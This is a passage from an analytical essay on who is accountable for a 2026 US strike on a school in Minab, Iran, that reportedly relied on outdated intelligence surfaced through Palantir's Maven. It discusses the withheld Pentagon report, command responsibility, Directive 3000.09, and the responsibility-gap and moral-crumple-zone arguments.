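Within a week, the first two stages of a routine damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. But President Trump cast doubt on this, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

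A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command has kept them since, and an official told CNN that it needed to examine failures going back years. Given the history of the database, that could plausibly explain a few months of delay. But Central Command carried out the strike and also controls the report on it, so in Bovens's terms, the actor is deciding what the forum may see.

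The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. One official said the separate investigation replaced it, while another source said both could have happened at once. The DIA's spokesperson pointed to its analysts' thorough work and did not directly address the flaws in its database, according to The Decoder.

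Palantir told Bloomberg that maintaining the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence are not its job, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. The first claim is reasonable, since the DIA maintained the record. The second depends on what Palantir had promised and what it had told users about Maven's limits. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault earlier, and a company that feared that inference might never improve its product.

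More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a further demand in July. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also said Congress had not received enough information. In September Representative Thomas Massie, another Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the resolution linked the strike to Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection.

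The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a provision in the House defence bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains this, a problem that a fixed date would avoid.

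A UN fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the Minab strike and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. Amnesty International (2026) had concluded in March that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, and called for those who planned and carried out the strike to be held accountable.

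No report had appeared by the midterm elections on 3 November. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the handling of the war once they control both houses of Congress in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. The majority party on a committee can issue subpoenas, so Congress may then be able to compel the release of information it has so far only requested.

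### Command responsibility

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible." Her statement describes the principle well, but it is a less reliable prediction of what will happen.

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who personally orders an unlawful attack is directly liable. Both kinds of liability require a war crime, which generally involves more than a mistake. In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 people over an air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

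The reported warnings therefore matter. An officer who sincerely believed a record that colleagues had repeatedly confirmed made an honest, though perhaps negligent, mistake, whereas one who approved the strike knowing that the record was badly out of date took a risk with other people's lives. Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of recklessness is enough for the relevant war crimes. It would be enough for military discipline, since US military law punishes even negligent dereliction of duty.

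Any prosecution would probably have to come from the United States itself, because neither it nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. International law also holds a state responsible for violations by its armed forces and obliges it to make reparation. The families in Minab could therefore have a valid claim against the United States even if no officer committed a crime, but they have no obvious court in which to bring it.

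### Whether US policy on autonomous weapons applies

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

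Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may bring potential targets to an operator's attention or rank them, provided that the operator selects the target. But this provision covers functions of a weapon system. Maven is a separate planning platform, and the missiles that hit Minab flew to coordinates that people had approved. The directive therefore doesn't seem to cover software that only recommends targets, even if that software influences far more strikes than any single weapon. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule doesn't apply to a system when a human makes the final decision.

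Maven is subject to the law of war, which applies to every strike, and to the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee how it applies those principles. The GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The vacancies make it less likely that anyone was asking whether commanders understood what Maven could and could not check, but they don't explain the strike, since nothing suggests that the office would have reviewed individual targets.

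### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), have argued that AI can leave nobody to hold responsible. We hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict how it will behave and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have predicted. If responsibility requires control, neither can fairly be blamed for what the machine does.

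Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), considering each party who might answer for a robot's war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns later. The officer who deployed it didn't choose the target either. The machine can't be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for civilian deaths.

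One reply is that the officer is responsible for the decision to deploy. Someone who releases an unpredictable weapon among civilians has accepted the risk, and can't use surprise at its exact choice as an excuse. Sparrow answers that the more autonomous the weapon is, the more we blame the officer for another agent's decision. The case for holding the officer responsible still seems strong when the officer had a more predictable alternative, and Thompson's point that ignorance doesn't excuse negligence supports it.

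Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argues that responsibility can be divided among the people who shape a weapon's use, including developers and the military and civilian leaders who set the conditions for it. This avoids putting all the blame on one person, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands.

Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments don't fit Minab well, because both depend on a machine whose behaviour its users couldn't foresee, and the reported failures at Minab were foreseeable. The GAO had criticised the database six years earlier, staff knew that the list of protected sites was out of date, and there were reportedly alerts that the intelligence was old. Officials also chose how many targets to strike in a day and how many people would look out for civilians, and they could have chosen differently.

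A version of the gap could still exist if Maven's ranking moved the site up the list for reasons nobody understands, or if it usually caught outdated records but inexplicably missed this one. Even then, commanders would have to explain why they relied on a check without testing how often it failed. The judge in the NEH case refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for answers it had adopted, and the same reasoning applies to an officer who approves a target.

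The larger difficulty at Minab is finding out who did what. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note seems to have done the job properly. The people who failed to link the systems, the reviewers who trusted the entry and the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings all contributed, to very different degrees. Without the report, nobody outside the government can say how much each contributed. If responsibility is never established, the reason will probably be secrecy more than machine learning.

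### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a complex system's failure can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the pilots' errors received more attention than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

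At Minab, the people most at risk of this are the imagery specialists and targeting staff who last looked at the site. They approved it, but they didn't choose the database, the deadline or the size of the civilian-harm team. The government has not yet publicly blamed any of them, so Elish's idea describes a danger here more than an outcome. The Belgrade bombing shows how it could happen, because the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others although the outdated databases were a failure of several agencies.

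The phrase "humans, not AI" could protect the leaders who decided how the analysts would work, if readers take "humans" to mean only the analysts who missed a wall in a photograph. The phrase is accurate only if it includes those leaders. Blaming AI can also protect them. A finding that staff relied too much on Maven, or that the software itself failed, leaves out the order to prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days.

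Whether staff can fairly be blamed for relying too much on Maven depends on what Central Command and Palantir had told them about it. If their training led them to believe that Maven checked how old the intelligence was, they had a reason to trust it, and whoever approved the training should answer for that. If they had been told to verify old records themselves, investigators would still need to ask whether they had time.
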